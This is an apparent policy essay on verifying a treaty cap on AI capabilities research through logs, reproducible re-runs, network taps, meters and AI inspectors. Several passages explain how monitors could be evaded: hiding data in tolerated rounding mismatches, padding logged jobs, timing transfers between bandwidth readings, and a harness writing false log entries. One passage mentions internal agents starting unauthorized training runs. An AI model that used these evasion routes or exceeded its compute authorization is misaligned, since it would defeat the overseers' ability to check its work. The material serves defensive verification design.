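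The formula is also poorly suited to a limit on research, because it is based on the number of records, while the limit is set in GPU-hours. If job 4417 were one record among a billion short requests, 3,200 draws would have about a three-in-a-million chance of including it. But the job used 0.29% of the facility's GPU-hours over two weeks, so if the verifier gave every GPU-hour the same chance of selection, 3,200 draws would have a 99.99% chance of including it. The prover could lower that chance by understating the job's hours, so the verifier would need to check them independently.

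### Why a second run can give a different answer

A model usually picks each token partly at random. These random choices are easy to reproduce if the prover records the *seed*, the number that starts the random number generator, but rounding is harder to reproduce.

Chips keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. Suppose a chip that keeps three digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 again gives 100. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

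A GPU splits long sums into parts, and the split can depend on the *batch size*, the number of requests it processes together. Different splits can give slightly different results, so the numbers behind session 4409's response may depend on how many other requests the server was handling. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the response then follows from a different token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt through the same software produced 80 different outputs, even with random token choice turned off.

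For an auditor, this creates an excuse. If honest re-runs often fail to match, a prover can blame a false record on rounding.

### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya proposes recording whatever determines the order in which numbers are added. In tests, two common inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, gave results identical to the last bit when five conditions stayed the same: the type of chip, the exact weights, the way the model was divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size. Only the batch size changes while a server is running, and it can be logged as one whole number per step. Some models with heavily compressed weights did not give identical results, because their software added numbers in whatever order the chip finished computing them.

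Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. For one part of a small model, it matched the real chip on all 71 million intermediate values. China could in principle use a program like this to check an American site without relying on American GPUs. So far, Cankaya's program covers only inference on Nvidia chips, and it does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of their weights for each token and include most leading models.

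A verifier that wants the speed of GPUs can use ones it doesn't trust. In Cankaya's design, a small trusted device gives the GPU the recorded input but withholds the prover's claimed output, so a compromised GPU can't simply copy it. The trusted device then compares the two outputs itself.

The other approach is to rewrite the *kernels*, the small programs that do the arithmetic, so that the batch size no longer affects the result. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published such kernels in 2025. Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead at about 61.5% for the original version and 34% for a later one, while Cankaya cites a 20% loss of throughput. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), throughput fell by 56% when a single request in a batch needed a reproducible answer. But *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using reproducible kernels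 throughout a frontier model "with minimal performance overhead". This is the most encouraging result for a treaty, because the model is large and in real use, and its developer had its own reasons to want reproducibility, such as easier debugging.

These kernels also remove rounding differences that, with ordinary software, can reveal that a prover processed more requests in a batch than it declared. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software that preserves these differences, but even then they are unreliable evidence. In Cankaya's tests, the batch size stopped affecting how a model processed its input once the input exceeded about 4,000 tokens, and research agents often resend conversations much longer than that. The batch size did usually still affect the calculations while the model was generating its response.

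Researchers are developing several methods that have lower overhead or are more rigorous. *LLM-42* generates text quickly, then checks it and redoes any tokens that differ from the reproducible result. *BlockLock* (2026) works with standard kernels by fixing the batch's size and shape, and *Vosti* (2026) formally proves in advance that the software will give the same answer each time. These methods all apply to text, and *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports no known tested equivalent for models that generate images.

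Training is harder to reproduce than inference because it involves more steps in which chips may add numbers in an unpredictable order. *DeepSeek-V4* describes reproducible kernels for training as well. A verifier might use them to re-run job 4417 from one saved version of the model to another and compare the fingerprints, much as Shavit proposed in 2023. Cankaya's experiments did not cover training.

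### Checking with some tolerance

If the prover's software is not exactly reproducible, the verifier can check whether a response differs from a re-run by more than rounding would explain. In DiFR, the verifier feeds the request and the recorded response through the model in one pass, which is several times more efficient than generating the response again. At each position, it uses the recorded seed to work out which token the model should have picked. More than 98% of tokens match in honest runs. When one doesn't, the verifier scores how far the recorded token fell behind the expected one, and averages the scores over many tokens.

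Karvonen and colleagues tested whether re-running samples could expose an operator that had secretly rounded a model's weights to four bits, a common way to save money. About 300 tokens of output were enough to identify the substitution almost perfectly, or two tokens if the operator also saved compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. However, the fingerprints show only that the model processed the text, which someone else could have written.

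Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the operator and verifier used different kinds of GPU, the standard score could not reliably detect a small change in the randomness setting of one mixture-of-experts model. A verifier would therefore do better using the same hardware and software as the operator, or using the exact method.

Tolerating mismatches when outputs are re-run also leaves room for hidden messages. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* uses similar scores to limit how much data a compromised server could hide in its responses. For one 30-billion-parameter model, the limit was less than 0.5% of what the responses could otherwise carry, so stealing the weights would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

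Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, show why a verifier should not react to a single mismatch. Across four models, honest re-runs differed on 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens, but 41% to 87% of responses contained at least one difference. Their detector accumulates evidence over many responses and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%. It caught a simple attack in every simulated trial, typically within 6 to 14 responses. Against a better-informed attacker who leaked information more slowly, it often failed to detect the leak within 250 responses.

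A prover under a treaty would be that better-informed attacker, because it runs the servers. The detector also needs a sample of honest responses from the same model and software to learn what normal rounding looks like. A company can produce this sample on its own servers, but a rival state would have to obtain one that the prover had not manipulated.

### The leak that remains

Cankaya and colleagues convert the 0.5% limit into about 0.1 bit per token. They then take the worst case, in which 200,000 GPUs generate text at full speed and the prover controls every response:

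200,000 GPUs × 2,000 tokens a second × 0.1 bit = 40 million bits a second.

At 40 Mbit/s, a one-terabyte model could leave the site in under three days. The example facility has half as many GPUs, so the transfer would take under five days there. The estimate of 200 days assumes much less traffic. With much more traffic, the same small percentage is a serious leak. Exact re-execution could reduce this leak toward zero, which is the main reason to prefer it to tolerant checking.

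Even much smaller leaks matter when the goal is to limit research. A prover that trains a secret model has to move terabytes to use it elsewhere, but an experiment's result may fit on a page, or just be which of two training recipes worked better. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one of the channels that would remain after exact re-execution could carry about 1,000 bits a day from a site with 200,000 GPUs. That is far too little to steal a model but enough to report a result. They accept that secret work inside the site combined with very small signals is the remaining danger, and that a verifier needs separate measures of chip use to detect it. The gateway also does not limit hidden messages in requests that enter the site.

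### Outward and internal links

So far the tap has been on a link that connects the chips to the people and programs using them. Engineers call such outward links *north-south*, and the internal links between chips, or between chips and storage, *east-west*. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, compares what each would show:

| Link | What crosses it | How much a tap could cover |
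|---|---|---|
| Outward | Requests, responses, code and commands | All of it |
| Internal, to storage | Datasets, model weights and saved versions of models | Probably all of it, as hashes |
| Internal, between chips | Intermediate results and training updates | A random sample |

The outward links are by far the easiest to cover. A unit of 256 GPUs serving customers would send out less than one gigabit a second, which a cheap network card can handle. The traffic on these links is also the easiest for an auditor to read.

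Which traffic is recorded depends on where the taps are placed. If the only taps were at the edge of the building and session 4409's harness ran inside, the agent could finish its work, launch job 4417 and read the scores without sending any traffic through a tap. Taps at the edge of each pod would capture the agent's calls to the model. Job 4417 would fill about four units of 256 GPUs each, so taps on the links between units could sample its training updates.

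With internal taps, the prover cannot store all the numbers that chips exchange, so it would have to regenerate them for an audit, and a single wrong bit would completely change the hash. Cankaya suggests that the taps might store the few samples themselves. Many racks also connect chips with copper cables, and a glass splitter cannot copy an electrical signal. Tapping these cables would take special electronics, help from the manufacturers and at least a year of preparation. Taps placed only between pods could miss an entire frontier training run, however, because some of Google's pods link more than 9,000 chips internally.

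### What engineers have built

Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on its rack of Nvidia H200 GPUs, but its announcement includes no results. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted racks of H100 servers with verification equipment inside a research cluster. A government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan there and publishes its findings, including failures, which should provide more convincing evidence than a developer's own demonstration.

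Many of the gateway's components already work in other settings. Germany's main stock exchange uses dozens of specialized taps to record and time its traffic, and university researchers have built a device that cleans packet headers and timing at 100 gigabits a second. But that device has a single owner whom everyone trusts, and Cankaya knows of no version hardwired into the simple, inspectable circuit that a treaty would probably need.

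Nobody has tested the complete gateway in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues have run only a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. Their high estimate of the example facility's outgoing traffic is about 320 gigabits a second, roughly 8,000 times as much. Faster equipment can probably handle that rate, since commercial taps already do. The mutual checks are less certain to withstand a state's best engineers, and Cankaya and colleagues call for specialists to attack the design before anyone relies on it.

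## Completeness: checking the logs against independent meters

A verifier can sample and re-run only work that left a record. Suppose the facility ran nine jobs and the prover logged eight of them, numbers 4412 to 4419. In the toy Merkle tree, those eight records have the root 26 whether or not the ninth job ran. The prover's signature is still valid, the witnesses countersign in good faith, and every inclusion and consistency proof succeeds.

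Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that this problem has no cryptographic fix. Applied to the example facility, their argument compares two possible histories of the same two weeks. In one, the log contains every capabilities job and the prover stayed within the limit. In the other, the prover also ran an unlogged job that took it over the limit. A verifier that reads only the prover's submissions has the same entries and checkpoint in both cases, so any test it applies must give the same verdict. "Compliant" would be wrong in the second history and "in breach" would be wrong in the first, so a verifier that must never be wrong can only answer that it cannot tell. Signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the checkpoint don't help, because an unlogged job changes none of them.

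The proof depends on the premise that the prover could have done the extra work without changing any record that somebody else writes. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a correctly signed agent log that lists three emails while the firm's mail gateway lists four. Financial auditors already look for gaps like this. They distinguish *occurrence*, meaning that the recorded events happened, from *completeness*, and test completeness by tracing from outside documents into the company's books.

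Zhao and colleagues also show that a breach is easier to prove than compliance. One authenticated violation is enough to prove a breach, but proving compliance requires outside evidence that would have revealed any violation. A verifier with incomplete outside records might therefore catch a dishonest prover but be unable to clear an honest one.

### What an outside ledger caught

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the record kept by the harness of aider, a coding tool, then altered the harness to write false entries during the run. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never produced in another 14. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

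Meanwhile, a separate process kept its own log at two points that the harness could not avoid. It copied every request and reply on the connection to the model, and it recorded each program started and each file changed on the computer. Comparing the two logs revealed omissions, which were text found only in the independent log, and inventions, which were text found only in the harness's log. The comparison exposed all 28 falsehoods.

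That was an easy test, because the researchers knew in advance what was false. In a harder one, they fixed the comparison rules before the runs, and the checks found 64 of 66 alterations. The check for inventions raised no alarms on 84 unaltered records. The check for omissions correctly flagged 15 of them, all from SWE-agent, a widely used harness. When the model requested several actions at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Under a treaty, then, a gap in the log would be a reason to investigate but weak evidence of cheating.

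The result carries over only partly to a data center. Dai and colleagues assume that the operator is honest and only the harness is suspect. They retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls as a safeguard against a dishonest operator, and every copy matched the ledger. A prover that runs its own models is also its own provider, so its copies would not provide an independent check. A ledger around session 4409 also would not record a training job started without an agent. The verifier needs instruments that respond to the chips' activity whether or not any program reports it.

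### A balance in GPU-hours

*Reconciliation* compares the log with such instruments. Every GPU-hour at the site must have gone somewhere, so

capacity = logged work + verified idle time + unexplained remainder.

Two weeks at the example facility might look like this. The capacity follows from the size of the site, and the other figures are invented.

| Item | GPU-hours | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
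| Capacity (100,000 GPUs × 336 hours) | 33,600,000 | 100% |
| Logged capabilities research | 3,300,000 | 9.8% |
| Other logged work | 27,600,000 | 82.1% |
| Verified idle time | 2,000,000 | 6.0% |
| Unexplained remainder | 700,000 | 2.1% |

The remainder equals about 2,080 GPUs running for the whole two weeks, or seven jobs the size of number 4417. The prover has declared 3.3 million GPU-hours of capabilities research against a limit of 3.36 million, so if even a tenth of the remainder was capabilities research, the prover broke the rule. The verifier can confirm compliance from the balance only if the remainder is no more than 60,000 GPU-hours, or 0.18% of capacity.

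The parties could agree to count unexplained hours as capabilities research. A prover with this remainder could then declare at most 2.66 million GPU-hours, which would give it a good reason to keep better records. The rule would also penalize the prover for every faulty meter, so the parties would argue about whether the meters were accurate instead of whether the prover had cheated. Dean and Larsen propose a milder approach for domestic companies, in which disclosures would list the discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and estimate the error rate, with no penalty for either.

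The prover can shrink the remainder by understating the capacity, overstating the logged work or declaring busy chips idle, so a small remainder is reassuring only if each of those terms has been checked separately.

### Counting chips

Inspectors who can walk through a known site can in principle count its chips exactly. The count matters because 3,000 undeclared GPUs would add about a million GPU-hours in two weeks, or 30% of the allowance, without leaving a gap in the balance.

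Sites with several types of chip pose another problem. Dean and Larsen would convert everything to a common unit, such as the work of one H100, and publish the conversion ratios. If a new chip does the work of 2.5 H100s but the agreed ratio is 2, a fifth of its capacity goes uncounted, even though nobody has hidden anything.

The count must also cover idle chips. Dean and Larsen's idle category includes spares kept ready, machines that are down and new racks not yet in service, and it makes up 7% of compute in their sample disclosure. At the example facility, 7% is 2.35 million GPU-hours, or 70% of the allowance, so the verifier cannot accept a claim that chips were idle without checking it.

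GPUs report their own activity, but Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out that current GPUs expose little information an outsider can trust, and that a resourceful adversary can modify them. The researchers explore whether measurements based on computation could indicate how heavily a chip is used.

### Power

Power meters are most useful when the rule is simple. The online essay *notes on software based compute usage verification* suggests that if an agreement required every GPU to be off, inspectors could visit the large data centers and see whether they were drawing huge amounts of electricity. The example rule lets most of the site keep working, so checking it requires much more precise measurements.

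This example assumes that each GPU, with its share of the host and the cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts when busy and 0.4 when idle. At full load the site draws 140 megawatts. A meter that reads 1% too low then misses 1.4 megawatts, which is the extra power 1,400 GPUs draw when they are busy rather than idle. Predicting how much power the logged work should have drawn introduces a larger error, because some workloads use more power than others. If that prediction is 5% too high, 7,000 GPUs could be doing unlogged work without the meter reading higher than predicted.

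Sensors on individual GPUs do better. Kimpson also tested the detector described earlier, which learns what declared work looks like, as a continuous monitor. In 188 episodes, prohibited training alternated with declared inference on the same chip. The detector caught every episode, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate 100,000 sensors would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The verifier would have to ignore all but long or repeated alarms, and a prover could try to stay below that threshold.

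The detector also depends on an accurate sample of declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the sample, the alarm was on for 99.97% of later idle time, which made the mistake obvious. Including undeclared work in the sample is more dangerous. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording the sample, the detector can learn to treat training as normal and then miss it without any sign of failure.

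Even a perfect power sensor could not enforce the example rule, because permitted and restricted work use the same arithmetic. If the prover replaced job 4417's filtered text with a new mixture designed to improve the model's coding, the GPUs would still multiply matrices of the same size in the same order, and the current would follow the same pattern. Kimpson's detector works because the declared work included no training. The example facility may train models for safety research and, within the limit, for capabilities research, so the sample would have to include training.

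### Links between chips

Bandwidth on the links between chips shows more clearly what kind of work is under way. Diana Sarbakysh and Art Moskvin measured it for *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a project supervised by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They connected two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 GPUs, by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link and recorded the traffic during different workloads.

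| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Generating text | About 10 kB/s |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kB/s |
| Ordinary training | About 1 to 3 GB/s |
| Training with rare synchronization | Almost none, with spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s |

Ordinary training used roughly 100,000 to 300,000 times as much bandwidth as text generation, because the servers had to combine their updates at every step. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a threshold between the two of 1 MB/s, which is far below the bandwidth of training but only a little above that of image generation.

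The last row shows an attempt to evade that threshold. With a method called DiLoCo, each server trained alone for 500 steps before exchanging results. This cut the total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the spikes still set off the alarm. A hard cap would be more effective than an alarm, since sending those 100 gigabytes at 1 MB/s would take 28 hours.

The prototype has large gaps as a tool for verifying a treaty. It took a reading only every 15 seconds, so a prover could time its transfers to fall between readings until they totaled more than 2 gigabytes in an hour, which would set off a second alarm. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeds the threshold, so it needs an exception. The monitor was software on the prover's own machines, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin call trivial to fake. They did not test reinforcement learning, which needs long stretches of inference,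 or methods that train only a small fraction of a model's weights.

Small experiments are the bigger gap in a limit on research. If the cap applied to links between units of 256 GPUs, the prover could run an experiment inside one unit without using a capped link. Over two weeks, a unit provides 86,000 GPU-hours, nearly enough for job 4417. Bandwidth caps would therefore do much more to stop a large secret training run than to stop the many short experiments that make up most research.

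### Network volume

The taps on the outbound links can count bytes exactly, and for inference the verifier can estimate chip use from that count. At 2,000 tokens a second per GPU and two bytes per token, 10,000 GPUs serving customers should send out 40 megabytes a second, not counting the packaging around the text. If the log assigns 10,000 GPUs to customers but only 32 megabytes a second leave the site, the output of 2,000 GPUs is missing.

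The prover could fill the gap with meaningless text that took no computing to produce, though re-running a sample would expose it. A shortfall in traffic casts doubt on the declared inference, but little traffic on a link does not show that the chips behind it are idle, because they may be training.

### Filling the memory

A chip needs memory for a model's weights and intermediate results, so a chip whose memory is full of other data cannot do much hidden work. In a test Cankaya describes based on this, the verifier fills the memory of the GPUs and their hosts with random data, which nobody can compress. The verifier then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and times the answers.

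A prover that had kept some memory free would have to fetch the missing data from another server or a disk. Memory inside the server responds in about 100 nanoseconds, while a request to another server takes one to two microseconds and a very fast disk takes at least three. Cankaya estimates that the delay from using another server would be about ten times the timing noise on a well-tuned connection. But to Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has shown that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's. Until someone does, inspectors could disconnect the server from its neighbors during the test.

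Filling a whole pod's memory takes tens of minutes, and filling its disks takes hours. Running the test for half an hour every two weeks would use 50,000 GPU-hours, or 0.15% of the facility's capacity. Running it daily would use about 2%.

The test shows only what the memory holds at that moment, so it is best suited to chips that the prover has declared idle. The verifier could leave the random data in place and ask about it at unpredictable times. To use the chip between checks, the prover would have to move the data out and get it back before the next one. These checks would provide the verified idle time that the balance requires. A chip doing declared work needs its memory, so the verifier could only ask for pieces of the data that the prover says it is holding.

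### Slack inside logged jobs

Suppose the taps have found the shortfall of 8 megabytes a second, and the prover replies that all 10,000 GPUs were serving customers, but at only 1,600 tokens a second each. Every response is genuine and passes when the verifier re-runs it. But if each GPU can manage 2,000 tokens a second, 8,000 of them could have produced the same output while the other 2,000 did something else. That would free 672,000 GPU-hours in two weeks, a fifth of the allowance, and the balance would show no remainder because the log accounts for all 10,000 GPUs.

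The prover's explanation might be true, since customer demand rises and falls and operators keep spare capacity for busy periods. Experiments are even harder to judge, because failed runs and debugging waste time at honest companies too. A prover could log job 4417 as four days on 1,000 GPUs, finish it in two, and use the other two days to run a capabilities experiment under the same entry. The power meter would show 1,000 busy GPUs for all four days, matching the log.

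A prover can also use padding to prepare for later cheating. If it wastes computing on repeated evaluations for the first few months, the chips really are busy and it gains nothing at the time. But the verifier comes to believe that those jobs normally need that much computing. The prover can later drop the useless work, keep logging the old figures, and use the freed computing for something else.

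Cankaya's answer is *resource accounting*. The verifier could use the settings that the prover records for re-runs, such as the batch size, to simulate how much memory and arithmetic the declared work required, then compare the result with the hours in the log. Cankaya only outlines the method and says that other researchers are still working on it. It should suit inference best, because the verifier can compare millions of similar requests. A one-off experiment may have no comparable runs, so the parties would probably have to set minimum efficiency rates and make the prover justify anything slower.

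### How small could the error be?

Dean and Larsen argue that measures beyond their basic procedure could hold error to about 6%, even under significant adversarial pressure. In their summary of the argument, they don't state what this is a percentage of. The more natural reading is the company's total compute, because the disclosures express each category as a share of that total.

On that reading, the error at the example facility equals 6,000 GPUs running full time, or about 2 million GPU-hours every two weeks. A prover could hide 21 jobs the size of job 4417 within it. If the prover also used its whole allowance, it would spend 16% of capacity on capabilities research under a rule that permits 10%. If the 6% is instead a share of the declared capabilities research, a prover using its whole allowance could hide only about 200,000 GPU-hours over the same period, equal to 600 GPUs running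 full time.

The estimate is also untested, and Dean and Larsen say in their blog post that they are not very confident in any given detail of their proposal. They wrote the proposal for companies with outside auditors on site, and a rival state would probably find it harder to get the error that low.

The parties could still verify a deep cut with an error of 6% of all compute. In Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure, capabilities research takes 64% of compute, so a company that actually reduced it to 16% would have cut it by three quarters. The error matters more when the parties care about the exact limit. If they could tolerate no more than 10%, they would have to set the limit in the agreement at 4% to allow for the error.

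## What the records can show about the purpose of an agent's work

Even if a log accounted for every GPU-hour at the example facility, the verifier might not know whether the prover had kept to its 10% limit, because someone has to decide which hours were capabilities research. Cankaya considers the covert use of approved models for banned purposes the hardest violation to detect, and expects that a system able to detect it would also detect unapproved models and secret training. Some banned uses, such as fraud, are fairly easy to recognize in a transcript, but capabilities research is harder because a safety researcher and a capabilities researcher may give an agent the same instructions.

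### Four meanings of "purpose"

Someone who asks what session 4409 was for might want to know what the agent did, what task it received, what project the task was part of, or how the company later used the result.

| Meaning | In session 4409 | Best evidence | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | The agent edited train.py and submitted job 4417 | Harness records, the job's code, a re-run | Little, if the records are true and complete |
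| Assigned task | Find out whether removing hacking tutorials makes a model less useful to attackers | The researcher's instruction in the transcript | Whether the researcher gave the whole reason |
| Project | Safety research | The owner's declaration, linked jobs, internal plans, interviews | Whether the label fits |
| Later use | Unknown in March | Later log entries | Uses outside the log, and uses still to come |

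A log is good evidence of what an agent did and, if it includes the transcript, of what the agent was asked to do. But researchers often give agents a fragment of work, such as "make this script faster", without explaining what it is for. Information about the larger project is mostly in plans, budgets and people's heads, and the log contains only a label that somebody chose. Anthropic plans to give its embedded outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have, so an evaluator there could probably ask the researcher. A foreign inspector could also ask, but would have less reason to believe the answer.

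In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a firm's agent emails a document to a press address after someone clicks to confirm the action. The log shows that the interface recorded a confirmation under an employee's account, but neither the log nor any additional record would show what the employee understood or intended.

Zhao and colleagues propose replacing vague claims with ones that can be checked against records. A checkable claim names the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Job 4417 was safety research" does not qualify. A better claim would be that, under version 3 of the agreed classification, no model or dataset from a job labeled "safety research" in March was used in a capabilities training run before September. An authenticated record of one such run would contradict the claim. To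 support it, the verifier would need a complete record of the training runs. If part of that record were missing, Zhao and colleagues would call the claim undecidable.

This turns a question about intent into one about files, though the phrase "capabilities training run" still needs a definition.

### Three hard cases

A log can record every line of an edit without establishing whether the edit should count as safety or capabilities work. Suppose that while editing train.py for the safety experiment, the agent in session 4409 also finds a way to make training 25% faster. Job 4417 then takes four days instead of five, which saves 24,000 GPU-hours. The edit helps a safety project, and that may be the agent's only reason for making it. But if an engineer copies the change into the company's shared training code, the company can use its full allowance of 3.36 million GPU-hours to do work that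 used to take 4.2 million. That gain of 840,000 GPU-hours recurs every two weeks and is 35 times the saving on the experiment.

Suppose another researcher tells an agent to remove duplicates and badly written pages from a collection of web text "for the next model". The records make the action and the task clear, but they don't identify the project. The cleaned text could be used to train a small model for studying deception or the company's next flagship model, and the researcher may not know which. A rule could settle this case by counting work for an unstated use as capabilities research, even if nobody discovers the purpose. The prover would then have a reason to state a use, and the verifier could check later jobs against that statement.

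In the third case, an agent writes 500 automatically scored programming problems to test whether a model could carry out a cyberattack. The company accurately logs this as safety research. Three months later, a different team uses the problems for reinforcement learning, since a test with automatic scoring already provides most of what that training needs. The label is now misleading, although nobody has altered the record. The company could not have prevented this by classifying the work more carefully at the start.

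### Classifying work by its effect

Dean and Larsen classify work by its effect, which largely avoids the question of intent. They count any work that improves capabilities at all as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. The main examples are experiments to improve algorithms or data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and the internal inference that supports any of these. AI classifiers and people would work together to sort the log entries.

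Under this definition, the faster training script and the cleaned web text both count, whatever model the text was for. The 500 problems could start as non-capabilities work, but the June training run would count. Job 4417 is borderline because data filtering is on Dean and Larsen's list, but this filter is meant to make a model worse at something. If the auditor counted the job, it would use 2.9% of the prover's two-week allowance.

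The publication of about 30 randomly drawn project descriptions is a check on the work that companies leave out of the capabilities total. The draw is weighted by compute, so large projects are more likely to come up. In the slowed-down version of their sample disclosure, Dean and Larsen give 11% of compute to non-capabilities research, which at the example facility would be 3.7 million GPU-hours. If job 4417 were a project by itself, it would make up 2.6% of that, and the chance of drawing it at least once would be

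1 − (1 − 0.026)^30 ≈ 55%.

In the version without a slowdown, the non-capabilities share is 4%, and the chance of selection would be 89%. So the same 30 descriptions provide weaker coverage when a cap gives companies more reason to classify work as exempt. An experiment of 1,000 GPU-hours would have less than a 1% chance of selection at the 11% share.

Publishing project descriptions lets outside researchers object when a supposedly harmless project looks like an obvious way to improve a model. Because the company writes the descriptions, publication would work better if the auditor also compared each one with the code and transcripts.

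### The safety work that a broad definition catches

This definition also covers a lot of safety research, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and thinks a regulator would find it very difficult to separate them because the company knows more than the regulator and the boundary is ambiguous. Under a 10% cap, mixed safety projects would have to compete with pure capabilities projects for the same GPU-hours, and a company in a race might well cut the safety projects first.

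Dean and Larsen reply that the exact definition matters little as long as a company cannot use its exempt internal compute in ways that greatly advance capabilities. Westover and Sheffield, who take a similar view, point out that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does. They propose exemptions so that companies can spend their remaining compute on safety and outsiders keep access to the models. They would consider dropping the exemption for "narrow safety activities" if it proved too hard to judge. Their test is whether reasonable experts would mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagreed about how much it helps.

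One modeling exercise gives some reason to err in this direction. The AI Futures Project modeled a company that uses 70% of its compute to serve customers, 25% for published safety research and 5% for capabilities research, and assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. Exempting safety research would then double the effective amount of capabilities research. The additional 5% is an assumption, so the true overlap could be much smaller or larger.

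Still, Dean and Larsen's short reply deals with loopholes better than with lost safety work. The parties could raise the cap to leave room for mixed projects, but the prover could then use the extra allowance for pure capabilities research. Overlap between safety and capabilities research also makes the cap harder to choose. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to test rules that fix the shares of compute before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. Committing early does little harm in those tests unless safety work also advances capability. Much real safety research seems to fit this exception, which suggests that the boundary between the two kinds of research matters more than the reply implies.

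Another safeguard is to require companies to publish the work itself, as the AI Futures Project's proposed minimum share of compute for safety research would. A company that used that compute for capabilities research would then be funding work that benefited all its competitors. Auditors could mostly check that the company had published the work, without having to judge its purpose. However, researchers might avoid using the company's production code, which would make their results less relevant to the models that matter. The group would therefore allow some exceptions and start the minimum at about 5% of compute, low enough to be tolerable even if all of it went to capabilities, before raising it to something like 25%. Any capabilities advance that was published would still speed up the work of everyone who read about it, including the other party to a treaty.

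IFP would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, set thresholds for them, and encourage companies that cross a threshold to move resources elsewhere. A list of activities is easier to compare with a log, because logs record actions well. But one permitted use of those resources is research that makes further automation safer, and deciding what qualifies raises the same problem of judging purpose.

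### AI inspectors and false alarms

Whatever definition the parties choose, someone has to apply it to many transcripts. Cankaya expects a verification system to screen millions of workloads a day, even with sparse sampling, and wants to avoid manual inspection where possible. A model acting as an AI inspector could do most of the reading, going through sessions and their linked jobs and flagging possible violations.

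Some violations should be relatively easy for the inspector to detect. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends tools to detect internal agents that egregiously misuse compute, for example by starting unauthorized training runs. The inspector can look for such misuse by comparing the task an agent received with the action it took, both of which a good log contains. Judging whether an authorized experiment mainly serves to advance AI capabilities is much harder.

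Even an accurate inspector would raise mostly false alarms if violations were rare. Suppose it reads a million sessions, and 1,000 of them (0.1%) break the rule. If it catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the permitted sessions, it flags 950 violations and 9,990 permitted sessions, so only 8.7% of its flags are right.

Catching every violation would raise the share of flags that are correct only slightly, to 9.1%. Cutting the inspector's false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. The verifier also can't learn much by counting flags, because a facility with no violations would still produce about 10,000, compared with 10,940 in the example. If the false-positive rate were 1.1% instead of 1%, that facility would produce 11,000.

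A second review changes the result considerably. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real violations that reach it and only 1% of the false alarms:

| | Sessions | Flagged by the inspector | Confirmed by the second review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 1,000 | 950 | 855 |
| Permitted sessions | 999,000 | 9,990 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are right | | 8.7% | 90% |

However, 145 violations now escape detection instead of 50. That may be acceptable against a covert adversary, which wants to avoid being caught, because the other 855 are still detected.

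The calculation assumes that the second reviewer doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, but a copy of the same model reading the same transcript probably would. If it wrongly confirmed half of the false alarms, only 15% of the confirmed flags would be right. The second stage therefore needs new evidence, such as the job's code, the resulting model or an explanation from the researcher. People could review the flags instead, but reviewing all 10,940 at half an hour each would take 137 people a full working week. If every session used one GPU-hour, as session 4409 did in the earlier estimate, the million sessions would use only 3% of the facility's two-week capacity.

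Because the rule limits GPU-hours, reviewers can start with the sessions that launched the largest jobs. The facility has room for at most 33,600 jobs of 1,000 GPU-hours or more in two weeks. If a separate session launched each job, a 1% error rate would give no more than 336 false alarms, which a small team could handle. The prover could split its research into smaller jobs, so the inspector should also rank projects by their total GPU-hours.

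The parties also have to agree on what a flag means. As with failed re-runs, the verifier cannot treat every error as cheating, so Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what typically causes false alarms. The prover would then disclose more at each step of an agreed investigation until the parties could attribute the problem to error or malice. In a dispute over purpose, a third outcome seems likely, in which both sides agree on the facts but disagree about the classification. An agreement would need someone to decide those cases and a record of past decisions to keep new ones consistent.

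### What written reasoning adds

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text is sometimes the most direct evidence of what an agent was trying to do. In session 4409, for instance, the agent might write that its faster script would also be useful for the next flagship. One of Cankaya's sample treaty rules would require states to keep such reasoning monitorable. The model would have to need the reasoning to do the task, and the reasoning would have to accurately reflect the model's goals and actions in a form supervisors can follow almost in real time.

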